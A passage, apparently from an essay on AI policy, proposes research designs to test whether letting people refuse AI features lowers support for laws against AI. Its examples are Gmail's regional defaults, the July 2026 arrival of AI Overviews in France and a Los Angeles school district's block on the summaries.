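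Comparisons between places would be harder to interpret but closer to real politics. Google leaves Gmail's smart features off by default in most of Europe and in Japan but usually on in the United States, where people are more worried about AI than in many other countries. That fits the prediction, but these places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

A better test would follow the same people before and after a company changes what they can refuse. AI Overviews reached France only in July 2026. Surveys from before and after that date could show whether French opinion of AI, and support for laws against it, moved more than in countries where the summaries had been available for years. Los Angeles offers a smaller test, because its school district has blocked the summaries for students while many other districts have not. If the prediction is right, support for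 laws against AI in schools should have fallen among parents there since the block, relative to similar parents elsewhere.
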